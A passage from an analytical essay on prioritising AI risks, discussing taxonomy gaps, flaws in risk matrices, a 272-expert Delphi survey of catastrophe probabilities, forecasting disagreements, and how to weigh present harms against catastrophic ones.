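The team acknowledges that Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the public. Older people who lose money to a voice-cloning scam may never post about it there. The method's main advantage is speed, since the posts about GPT-4o appeared within days, whereas a new framework can take months or years. It is a good way to notice a harm, but because Reddit's users are unrepresentative, it is a poor way to estimate how many people suffer that harm.

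### Deskilling and addiction

Some harms are included in the taxonomies but still get little technical work. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that two examples are addiction to AI systems and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let AI do the thinking.

A keyword search covered two sources. The first was the technical documentation that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek published for their main models between 2022 and 2025. These documents discussed discrimination from the start and increasingly discussed cyberattacks and weapons, but they said much less about how overreliance affects users' minds. The second was the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. In 2025, about 2,000 of roughly 18,000 papers concerned AI safety, and ten concerned cognitive or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none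 on deskilling.

The gap is so large that better keywords probably wouldn't close it, though a keyword search does miss papers that use other words for the same problem. Psychologists and doctors also tend to publish elsewhere, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say the subject gets considerable attention in other academic fields and the media. It would be more accurate to say that AI engineers have overlooked the subject than that everyone has.

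They suggest five reasons for the gap, which they present as their own impressions and not as findings.

- Companies work first on harms that the law already covers.
- Companies earn more when people use their products a lot, so they have little reason to discourage heavy use.
- A violent image is easy to identify, while the loss of a skill shows up slowly and over many conversations.
- Researchers who need publications choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
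- Academics tend to follow the industry's agenda, because it has the money, computers and staff.

The second reason is the most distinctive because, with most harms, a safer product also appeals more to customers, whereas a chatbot that told people to stop using it and think for themselves might lose customers.

A third of the expert frameworks mention overreliance and unsafe use, and about the same share mention the loss of human agency, a subdomain whose description includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". An official who looked for neglected subjects among those the frameworks rarely mention would therefore have overlooked these harms, even though the conferences had published almost nothing on them.

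Attention to the problem also varies widely across the sources. Overreliance and loss of agency make up 7% of researchers' entries, 2% of incidents and 0.6% of developers' mentions. On Reddit, addiction to AI is one of four subjects in a category that accounts for 14% of posts. None of these figures measures how many people have lost a skill or can't stop using a chatbot. Estimating that would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who use AI less.

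### The car that wouldn't start

Experiments suggest that readers don't keep in mind that a list is incomplete, which makes all these omissions more damaging. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. The full diagram had six named causes, including the battery and the fuel system, and a branch for "all other problems". People attributed about 8% of failures to that last branch.

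Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. The second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", which now had to include those three causes, but their average was 14%. People mostly left the missing causes out of their estimates, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

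Some people may have moved a missing cause to a remaining branch, for instance by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. Even so, a reader who wanted to know how often the listed causes were to blame would have been badly misled. This example was about cars, which people understand far better than they understand AI.

The result supports Koessler and Schuett's warning about taxonomies that look complete. That appearance is most dangerous when people use a list to show that they have finished. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organizations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. An auditor who sees 24 completed boxes will feel reassured. The Domain Taxonomy has no "other" category, so she won't find a reminder on the form that it might omit some risks.

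A living database can be corrected when it leaves something out. The MIT team takes suggestions through a public form, reviews them twice a year and logs each change. Multi-agent risks show that this can work, since all five frameworks that mention them are recent and a list printed in 2023 would still omit them.

Updating the database is a good reply to the complaint that the list is incomplete, but a weaker reply to the complaint that it looks complete. The team adds a missing harm only after someone has noticed it, included it in a broad framework, published that framework in English and brought it to the team's attention. Between March and December 2025, the team received 78 suggestions and accepted nine. Today's users still can't see what next year's edition will add. The growth from 967 entries to 1,725 may even worsen the second problem, because a longer list looks more complete.

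Adding a box for "something not on this list" would take little effort and be worthwhile, but the people in the experiment had such a box and still put too little in it. A safer practice would be for a review team to write down its own worries before anyone opens the checklist. Any worries that aren't on the checklist are then direct evidence of what it leaves out.

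## Ranking harms by severity and likelihood

A team that writes down its own worries before opening a checklist will end up with a fuller list, but it still has to rank the entries. That requires estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then combining the two estimates.

### Expected harm

The usual way to combine them is to calculate expected harm. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of a risk, multiplies the probability p of each outcome by its severity s, and adds the results:

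expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Suppose an AI system that schedules hospital treatment has a 90% chance of killing nobody next year, a 9% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The expected harm is 0.9 + 10, or 10.9 deaths, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the least likely outcome. If the true chance of that outcome is 0.1%, the total falls to about two deaths. The total therefore depends mostly on the probability that is hardest to estimate.

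The formula needs severity in a unit that can be added up, such as deaths, but surveys often use a five-point scale. This scale is ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. Averaging these scores can produce a different ranking from expected harm, as the two risks below illustrate with invented numbers.

| Outcome (score) | Deaths | Medical errors | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
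| Negligible (1) | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Minor (2) | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Substantial (3) | 50 | 40% | 15% |
| Severe (4) | 10,000 | 45% | 15% |
| Catastrophic (5) | 2 million | 5% | 20% |

Medical errors rank above the pathogen by average severity score (3.45 against 2.65), but the pathogen ranks higher by chance of catastrophe (20% against 5%) and by expected deaths (about 402,000 against 105,000). The rankings differ because an increase from 10,000 deaths to 2 million raises the severity score no more than an increase from none to 50.

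### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Many organizations avoid the arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a table with levels of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a color, such as green for low risk and red for high. Staff place a risk in a cell and read off its priority. The World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service both use risk matrices.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that this procedure can rank risks in the wrong order. His simplest case is a two-by-two table. A risk counts as high if both its frequency and severity are high, low if both are low, and medium if only one is high. The true size of a risk is its frequency multiplied by its severity.

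Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, with "high" meaning above 0.5. Suppose also that worse harms are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. The proof then takes three steps.

1. A risk is in the low cell when its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. Its true size, severity × (0.75 − severity), is then at least 0.125.
2. A risk is in a medium cell when its severity is below 0.25 or above 0.5. Its true size is then always less than 0.125.
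3. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one.

For instance, a risk matrix can rate a harm with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 as medium, although its true size is only 0.035. The same matrix rates a harm with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 as low, although it is four times as large. On comparisons like this, the matrix does worse than choosing at random, which would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, adds that matrices can also make ranking errors when frequency and severity are unrelated, though less often.

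Severe harms are often rarer than mild ones, partly because organizations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81.

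The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order. Epstein-Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while TT virus, which it rated low, had a calculated risk of 3. The researchers found lower risks rated above higher ones only after generating extra cases from the trend in the data. Two of these cases were rated medium with values of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus was rated low with a value of 10 on the same trend. The low category also grouped real risks that differed a thousandfold.

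Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them. This seems reasonable, though the test was lenient. They derived their severity numbers from the same categories they used in the matrix, which made agreement more likely.

AI risks probably meet Cox's condition too, since chatbots often give slightly wrong answers and rarely, if ever, help someone start a pandemic. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the ratings with real quantities, expressed as ranges. A hospital could do this for wrong doses by counting them, but nobody can count AI-made pandemics, so a ranking that includes them has to rely on judgment.

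### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest attempt to collect such judgments across the whole range of AI risks is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, although 79% came from Europe or North America. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

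The experts answered questions about the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The comments they saw between rounds were anonymous, so no opinion carried extra weight because of who held it. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm.

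| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
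| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the threshold in any one area, so a $100 billion loss qualified even if nobody died. The other seven areas were infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

Experts assessed the harms under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments keep their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, organizations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

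The mean severity of a risk is its average score on the scale from 1 to 5. For example, one expert on discrimination gave substantial harm a 70% probability, severe harm 30% and catastrophe zero, for a mean of 3.3.

### The five risks at the top

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last two columns show how the chance of catastrophe changes with pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues report the first three decreases, and the other two were calculated by subtraction.

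| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 10 |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | About 7 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% | Between 3 and 8 |

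Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: the three shown in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

The order of the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth on a scale that spans four points. The expert on discrimination gave a score just 0.19 below the top score without expecting any catastrophe.

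The risks differ more in their chance of catastrophe than in their mean severity, and the two measures rank them differently. False information is fifth by mean severity but no higher than seventh by chance of catastrophe. The risks ahead of it on the second measure include governance failure, at about 14%, and misalignment, which fell from about 17% to 9%. A government could defend putting false information near the top of its priorities if it wanted to reduce ordinary harm, but it would probably start with weapons and dangerous capabilities if it wanted to prevent the worst outcomes.

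Even on this measure, the intervals for the first and fifth rows overlap. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't allow for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

### What the mitigation scenario measures

Mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The falls in the chance of catastrophe varied more, but Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't establish whether the risks with the biggest falls are the easiest to reduce. Experts may have thought those risks more tractable, known of measures already underway, or started with higher estimates that had more room to fall.

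The last explanation is probably incomplete. If mitigation cut every risk by the same proportion, the biggest risks would lose the most points. But the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the larger estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by about 43%. The difference may reflect a belief that governments can restrain a race more easily than they can stop attackers, but the intervals are so wide that it may also be noise.

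The description of the scenario was also brief, so one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another an international treaty. The researchers kept it short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. That is a good reason, but the lack of detail means the second set of estimates doesn't show what any particular policy would achieve.

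### Experts who rate their own fields

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their main concerns. The number of raters per risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. People who have worked on a risk for years may know it best, but they may also have chosen to work on it because they were already worried.

If specialists in every field exaggerated equally, the estimates would be too high but the order would still be right. The gaps at the top are so small, though, that the order could change if cybersecurity experts exaggerated a little more than misinformation experts.

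Worried people may also have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. For illustration, suppose half of all experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 15% and half put it at 3%, so the average is 9%. If the worried half replies twice as often, the survey average will be 11%, which puts the risk in the group above 10%.

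Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems but reply that comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They describe the 10% level as a reference point for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. They also write that the figures summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

These replies are fair, but they weaken another claim by the same team. The results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would require action. It cites American dam safety guidelines in support. A dam inspector can compare an engineering estimate with the limit for tolerable risk, whereas the Delphi study has only an average of beliefs that it describes as uncalibrated. Those beliefs may still justify strong precautions, but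 nobody has shown that the risk has reached the limit.

### What forecasters expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Many were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert at 0.35%. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the experts' estimate and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'.

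Much of that gap comes from how the questions defined catastrophe. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, died within five years. The Delphi threshold was a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable damage to society. A person could consistently expect the second kind of catastrophe and almost rule out the first.

The tournament figures are also medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high estimates can raise. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. A mean of 10% therefore doesn't imply that a typical panel member estimated 10%.

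It isn't clear whose judgment deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than participants had expected.

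That is a reason to doubt the 0.01% figure, which also dates from October 2022, before ChatGPT's public release. But someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill hundreds of millions of people by 2030.

More discussion may not close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side changed the other's views much.

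Saeri and colleagues write that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. They cite the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. The 36 people who had answered it gave a 25% chance of an event that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

This is weak support. The threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's, the threshold for money is twice as high, and the deadline is more than a year later. The question also excludes disasters that people cause deliberately, as the LessWrong post *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains, so it leaves out most of what the Delphi study classes as weapons and cyberattacks. Also, any figure from 2.5% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 25%.

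### Why overreliance was both 8th and 20th

At the end of the survey, every expert could see all 24 risks and choose up to three that most concerned them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence at scale (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so experts chose these five only about twice as often as they would have by chance.

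This question partly checks the severity ratings, because experts weren't confined to their own fields. Weapons and power centralization ranked high both among the concerns and by severity, but overreliance and unsafe use came eighth among the concerns and 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may have chosen risks outside their field that were on their minds, or they may have cared about something the severity scale didn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because none of the ten areas of harm is psychological. If millions of people became emotionally dependent on a chatbot or lost the ability to write a letter, an expert would have had no obvious place to record it. An official who used only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom, partly because the scale has no clear category for such harms.

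The same problem was worse for AI welfare, because no area of harm covered damage to AI systems themselves. Experts told the researchers that they had struggled to answer questions about it. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and asked readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. It is still included in the statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

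The same threshold could also be read in different ways. One expert on discrimination expected at least 100 deaths over the five years but estimated the financial damage at $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which would be catastrophic, but the damage from a single year falls in the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion that no level covers. The team had created this gap by raising the catastrophic threshold after testers pointed out that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A sixth level would have closed the gap, but the researchers judged that it would make a long survey harder for little gain in precision.

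### Why the probabilities don't add up

The study doesn't support combining eighteen risks with a 10% chance each into an overall probability of catastrophe. Adding the chances gives 180%, which is impossible. Assuming that the risks are independent gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18).

The risks overlap. Developers might race to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and a criminal might then use it in a cyberattack. That attack could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An expert who rates competition as catastrophic is therefore probably thinking of harms that also belong in other rows.

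The chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%, if the risks overlapped completely, and could approach certainty if they hardly overlapped. Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated and that they didn't estimate this combined probability, so a government that needs it has to ask for it in a separate question.

### How the size of a category changes its rank

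Overlap makes totals unreliable, and the choice of categories can make the ranking unreliable too. In the invented example below, at most one catastrophe can happen, so the probabilities can be added. The first column ranks four risks, the second splits the top risk into three parts, and the third merges the two risks that concern information.

| Rank | Original categories | Weapons split | Information merged |
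|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons & cyberattacks, 20% | Power centralization, 16% | Information harms, 22% |
| 2 | Power centralization, 16% | False information, 12% | Weapons & cyberattacks, 20% |
| 3 | False information, 12% | Cyberattacks, 11% | Power centralization, 16% |
| 4 | Loss of shared reality, 10% | Loss of shared reality, 10% | |
| 5 | | Biological weapons, 6% | |
| 6 | | Autonomous weapons, 3% | |

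Each of the three columns has a different risk at the top, although nobody's views of the risks have changed. A minister who funded only the first item would fund a different problem depending on who had drawn up the list.

The Delphi study's ranking could easily have been different, because the MIT taxonomy treated misalignment and dangerous capabilities as a single subdomain until a late revision. If the experts had rated them together, the combined chance of catastrophe would have been at least 21.5% and perhaps as high as 38%, which could have put that subdomain far ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons and cyberattacks category is itself very broad, covering both national programs for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools.

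The arithmetic so far assumes that people's beliefs stay the same when the categories change. Psychologists have found that beliefs often change too, an effect called partition dependence. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes Fox and Rottenstreich's 2003 explanation, in which people start from an "ignorance prior" that gives every listed alternative the same probability.

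In the invented example, a person who starts this way assigns weapons and cyberattacks a quarter of the total danger when they form one category out of four, and half when they form three out of six. If she then adjusts too little for what she knows, splitting the category makes the same danger look bigger in total, even though each part ranks lower. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020), which reviews related research, reports that people also tend to give an attribute more weight when it has its own category than when it is part of a larger one.

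Splitting a category doesn't always raise its judged probability. In another experiment in the 2009 paper, people judged death from disease to be less likely when the question divided disease into pneumonia and a remainder that included diabetes and cirrhosis. The unlikely example may have made the whole category seem less likely. So an official can't correct for partition dependence by subtracting a fixed amount from every finely divided risk.

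Most of these experiments asked people to judge unfamiliar events, and experts may be less susceptible in their own fields. But the experienced mechanics who judged why a car wouldn't start also failed to allow for causes missing from their diagram.

The severity scale could have produced a similar effect, because it is also a list of alternatives. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the panel's highest figure of 21.5%. The similarity doesn't show that the experts were guessing, since their estimates varied between risks and fell when they considered mitigations. Researchers could test for the effect by giving half of a future panel a scale with more levels below "catastrophic" and seeing whether the estimates fall.

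Saeri and colleagues accept that their categories may hide important distinctions. They explain that each expert already had to rate severity in two scenarios, along with the vulnerability and responsibility of various groups, and that finer categories would have made the survey too long. They suggest dividing only the highest risks in future work. That would be worth doing, but dividing only those risks would also lower the rank of each part. It would be fairer to rank every risk under several reasonable divisions and trust only the results that hold under all of them.

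### Disagreements about facts and about values

The experts agreed much more about who is exposed to harm than about how likely the worst harms are. They rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. They saw information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. They gave the highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them.

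Saeri and colleagues counted a vulnerability rating as a consensus only if, among other conditions, at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". The 81% is more impressive because the test is stricter for the top rating. Only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5, while any answer from 2 to 4 is within one point of a median of 3.

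The researchers say that disagreements over vulnerability are mostly factual. Better records of where companies use AI and what happens when it fails would help settle who is exposed. They say disagreements over responsibility are mostly about values. Two experts could agree on exactly how a data center's customer caused an accident and still disagree about whether the data center's owner should pay.

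Questions about severity differ in how much past evidence can help answer them. The cost of cybercrime is a factual question, and forecasts can be based partly on existing damage. Whether AI will concentrate power in a few hands by 2030 is also a factual question, but there is no past rate from which to estimate its likelihood, and by the time the answer is known it could be too late to act. The experts disagreed more about such risks, and the researchers suggest having people with opposing views design studies together.

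The scale ranks permanent authoritarian rule alongside a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that a hundred million may be a closer match. No study could settle which comparison is right. Saeri and colleagues adapted the best existing scale they could find and tested their version on six people, which helps show that the scale is practical but doesn't justify its moral weights.

Whether to rank harms by average severity or by the chance of catastrophe is partly a value judgment. A government can accept the same estimates as its critics and still rank false information below misalignment because it cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes. Slattery told Burnham, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," and described the results as what experts consider worth attention now. Read that way, the study gives officials good reason to look closely at about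 seven risks, but no good reason to fund the first-ranked risk before the fifth.

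## Whether present and catastrophic harms can share one ranking

The seven or so risks that stood out in the Delphi study have little in common. False information misleads people every day, but misalignment has not yet caused a disaster on the scale the experts feared. To rank both on one list, an official needs a unit that can measure both a familiar injury and an unprecedented catastrophe, and the obvious candidates are deaths and money.

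### A hundred thousand dollars a death

The Delphi severity scale implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. Its top level starts at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. If those are equally bad, one death is as bad as losing $100,000. The rate varies along the scale.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
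| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | Just over 1 million | $100 billion | About $100,000 |

US regulators use a much higher figure, the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their own risk of dying next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death among them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

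The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. The US health department's central estimate is $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). Even the bottom of that range is 66 times the Delphi rate. At the transportation department's figure, a million deaths are as bad as a $14.2 trillion loss, and a $100 billion loss is as bad as about 7,000 deaths.

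The scale treats a purely financial disaster as catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than a deadly one. A pathogen that kills 900,000 people is only severe, unless it also does enough damage of another kind, while a $100 billion fraud is catastrophic. Yet if each death is valued at $14.2 million, the pathogen does about 128 times as much harm as the fraud. Raising the financial threshold to $14.2 trillion, or lowering the threshold for deaths to 7,000, would move deadly risks up the ranking relative to financial ones.

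Nobody can calculate how far each risk would move, because the experts gave one set of probabilities for each risk without dividing it among deaths, money and the other areas of harm. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts concentrated on one area, perhaps money because it is easy to quantify. Weapons and cyberattacks would probably stay near the top, since they already ranked there on a scale that gives deaths little weight.

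The regulators' figures don't prove that the Delphi rate is wrong, because they come from choices about small risks. The EPA says its rules typically lower a person's annual risk of death by at most one in 1,000. The amount people will pay for such reductions doesn't show how bad it would be for a million people to die at once.

The figures also reflect American incomes. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life grows in step with income over time. If the same rule held between countries, $100,000 would be the right figure for a country with about 1/140 of American income, and only the poorest countries have incomes close to that low. Applying the rule would also mean treating poor people's deaths as less important, which many people would reject.

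Every estimate of the value of a statistical life involves moral choices. The EPA recommends the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income. A draft of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance proposed using twice the adult value for children. The commission has now withdrawn the guidance, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### Harms without a price

Loss of democratic control is harder to value in money than death is. An economist could ask people what they would pay to make a dictatorship slightly less likely, but rich people could pay more, so their wishes would dominate the total. That conflicts with one of the aims of democracy, which is to give rich and poor people an equal vote.

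The benefit-cost test, the usual test for public policy, has a related problem. According to the EPA, a policy passes if the people who gain from it could in principle compensate those who lose, even if they never do. Under a permanent dictatorship, the losers would have no way to demand compensation. The EPA also says the test ignores how gains and losses are distributed, so policymakers need other information too.

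Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression and don't claim to know. Their scale nevertheless puts such suppression on the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. An expert who thinks that level is far too low or far too high must either use it anyway or substitute her own without saying so.

Some comparisons are possible without an exchange rate, because some rankings hold under any reasonable rate. Suppose one project would prevent 100 deaths and another would prevent $500 million of fraud. The first is better if a death counts for more than $5 million, which is true throughout Kearsley's range but not at the Delphi rate. If the second project would prevent $1 billion of fraud, the break-even point is $10 million a death. That falls inside Kearsley's range, so ranking the two projects requires a further judgment about values. For harms with no credible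 range, an official could keep a separate list, as the EPA once did when it ranked environmental problems separately for different kinds of damage.

### The argument that catastrophes come first

Suppose officials did agree on a unit. Many people think catastrophic risks would then take priority over everything else. Their argument has several steps.

1. The priority of a risk should depend on its expected harm.
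2. A catastrophe could be many thousands of times as severe as a typical present harm, because it could affect everyone alive.
3. The probability of catastrophe is not low enough to cancel out that difference.
4. Catastrophes therefore have the larger expected harm.
5. A given amount of effort reduces expected harm at least as much when people spend it on catastrophes.
6. Catastrophes should therefore come first.

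The third step can use numbers from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as one that kills more than roughly 800 million people. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, which implies at least 80,000 expected deaths. The AI experts' median was 0.35%, which implies at least 2.8 million. There is no reliable count of deaths from ordinary AI failures and misuse, but if they kill 5,000 people a year, the total over the same eight years would be 40,000. Expected deaths from catastrophe would then be at least twice that total on the superforecasters' figure and at least 70 times on the experts'.

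None of these numbers includes anyone who hasn't been born, so a person who cares only about people alive today can accept every step above. Some versions of the argument also count all the people who would have lived if humanity had survived. This approach is associated with longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a central moral priority. Critics sometimes assume that everyone working on AI safety is a strong longtermist, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as an oversimplified narrative.

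The fifth step is easy to overlook. Saeri and colleagues read ISO 31000 as advising organizations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Under the superforecasters' figure, that would give a third of the budget to present harms, so it differs from a policy of putting catastrophes first. Neither policy follows from the first four steps, because nobody may know how to reduce a large risk.

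### Uncertain odds and certain victims

Critics of the argument often start by questioning its probabilities. The Delphi experts' typical scores clustered around "substantial" harm, but the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. These critics argue that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm gives a result that is also a guess.

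Defenders can reply that an official doesn't need an exact probability, only a judgment about whether it is above or below the break-even point. If present harms cause 40,000 deaths, a catastrophe that kills 800 million has the larger expected harm if its probability is above one in 20,000, or 0.005%. The AI experts' estimate is 70 times the break-even point, while the superforecasters' is only twice as high and could easily be wrong by that much, so the reply is much stronger for someone who trusts the AI experts.

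Leaving out an uncertain number also biases the result. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the EPA has stopped calculating the monetary value of lives saved when it sets rules on fine particles and ozone, saying that its past valuations were too uncertain. But a benefit with no monetary value adds nothing to the total, so the calculation treats those lives as worth zero. Because air pollution harms people now, this example shows that demanding precise numbers can hurt present victims as well as hypothetical ones.

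Uncertainty is a bigger problem for versions of the argument that count the far future. If a catastrophe would prevent a trillion future lives, the break-even probability falls to one in 25 million. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, so the conclusion would depend almost entirely on how many future people someone chose to count.

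A different objection is that some victims have claims that don't depend on expected value. If an employer's biased hiring tool has kept 400 women from getting interviews, the employer owes them a remedy and can't refuse on the grounds that a pandemic would be worse. The value of a statistical life doesn't help with such cases, since the EPA stresses that it isn't what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

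This objection succeeds against anyone who would suspend enforcement of discrimination law to fund research on pathogens. It is less persuasive about money that nobody is owed. The employer has a duty to the women because it harmed them, but a ministry choosing its next research grant hasn't wronged either group of possible beneficiaries. Nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe before 2030 is already alive, and they too can object to a company that exposes them to a serious risk without their consent. A sensible way to respect both kinds of claim is to meet the legal and moral duties first and rank only what remains.

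The last objection to a single ranking is that present harms are almost certain to continue. Multiplying severity by probability already accounts for this, since it gives a near-certain harm more weight than an equally severe but unlikely one. The objection therefore works only if certainty should add weight beyond this.

Suppose a ministry can either save 20 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million. The expected number of lives saved is 20 for the first option and 100 for the second, but the second will almost certainly save nobody. Someone can accept this arithmetic and still prefer the first option. If the ministry could make millions of independent bets like the second, the average result would come to favor betting, but humanity has only one future and can't repeat the bet.

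The disagreement shrinks as the probability rises. Few people would choose to save 20 lives for certain over a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 million. Someone who refuses to gamble on tiny chances therefore still has reason to take seriously a catastrophe whose probability is several percent. People have to act before the catastrophe is certain, because by then it may be too late.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

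The argument so far has assumed that present harms and catastrophes are separate. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and her paper distinguishes two ways AI might cause one.

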